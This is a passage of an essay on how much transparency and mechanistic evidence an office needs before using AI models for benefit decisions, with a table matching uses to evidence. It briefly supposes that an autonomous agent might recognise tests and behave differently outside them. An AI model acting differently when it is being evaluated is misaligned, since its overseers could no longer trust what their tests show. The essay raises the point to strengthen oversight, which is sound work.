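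Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that in two kinds of situation algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people. They apply this argument to automated transport, among other things.

Two differences between clerks and models support asking for more evidence about the models. First, we know a great deal about how people fail. A clerk who passes an exam on the benefit rules can almost certainly recognise a joke application, so the examiner doesn't need to test for that. A model that passes the same exam may make a mistake that no person would, as CLIP did when it classified an apple by the paper label stuck on it. Second, a hundred clerks will make a variety of mistakes, but one model used in a hundred offices will make the same mistake in all of them, so an applicant it wrongly flags can't get a different result by applying at another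 office.

In some ways, though, a model is easier to examine than a person. An auditor can run the same application through it a thousand times, changing one fact each time, whereas a clerk would soon notice and might start to behave differently. Asking the model's developer for this evidence is fair because it is easy to provide. The office can hold the clerk and the model to the same standard, such as a limit on wrong refusals, and still require more evidence that the model meets it.

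### Which uses need mechanistic evidence?

Medical researchers have tried to separate the uses of AI that need an explanation from those that don't. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem where it could keep a model from working in new settings or keep clinicians from using it well.

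A deployer can usually rely on a model's record if mistakes soon become visible, if people can correct them without much harm, and if the model works in the same conditions as those of its tests. It needs evidence about the mechanism when the law or its own rules forbid the model to use certain facts, when even a rare failure would be disastrous, or when the system might recognise a test. For some uses, that would mean:

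| Use | Evidence from results | Evidence about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the office's post | Spot checks by staff | Not needed |
| Helping a doctor to read scans | Trials in the hospitals that will use the model, and regular audits | Helpful before a change of scanner or patients, but not essential if the hospital tests again |
| Scoring benefit applications | Full checks on random samples, and a trial of how flags affect investigators | Needed to check which facts the model uses and whether any of them stands in for a forbidden one |
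| Paying or refusing grants without a person | All of the above, with tests that the agent is unlikely to recognise | Needed, including evidence of how the agent behaves outside tests |

The office can meet these needs by choosing a model that people can read directly, which *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends for all high-stakes decisions. If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, London's objection no longer applies, because no patient or applicant gets a worse result in exchange for an explanation. The office should look for such a model before it buys anything else. Babic and colleagues warn that simple models are hard to build for text and images, and that one as accurate as an opaque model may not exist.

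The office may therefore find that nobody can supply the mechanistic evidence it needs for an agent that reads letters and bank statements. It could still let the agent pay grants and send every proposed refusal to an investigator, who would read the file before seeing the agent's proposal. The office would need much less evidence about the agent for this smaller role, because a wrong payment would only lose the office some money, while a wrong refusal could leave a household homeless.
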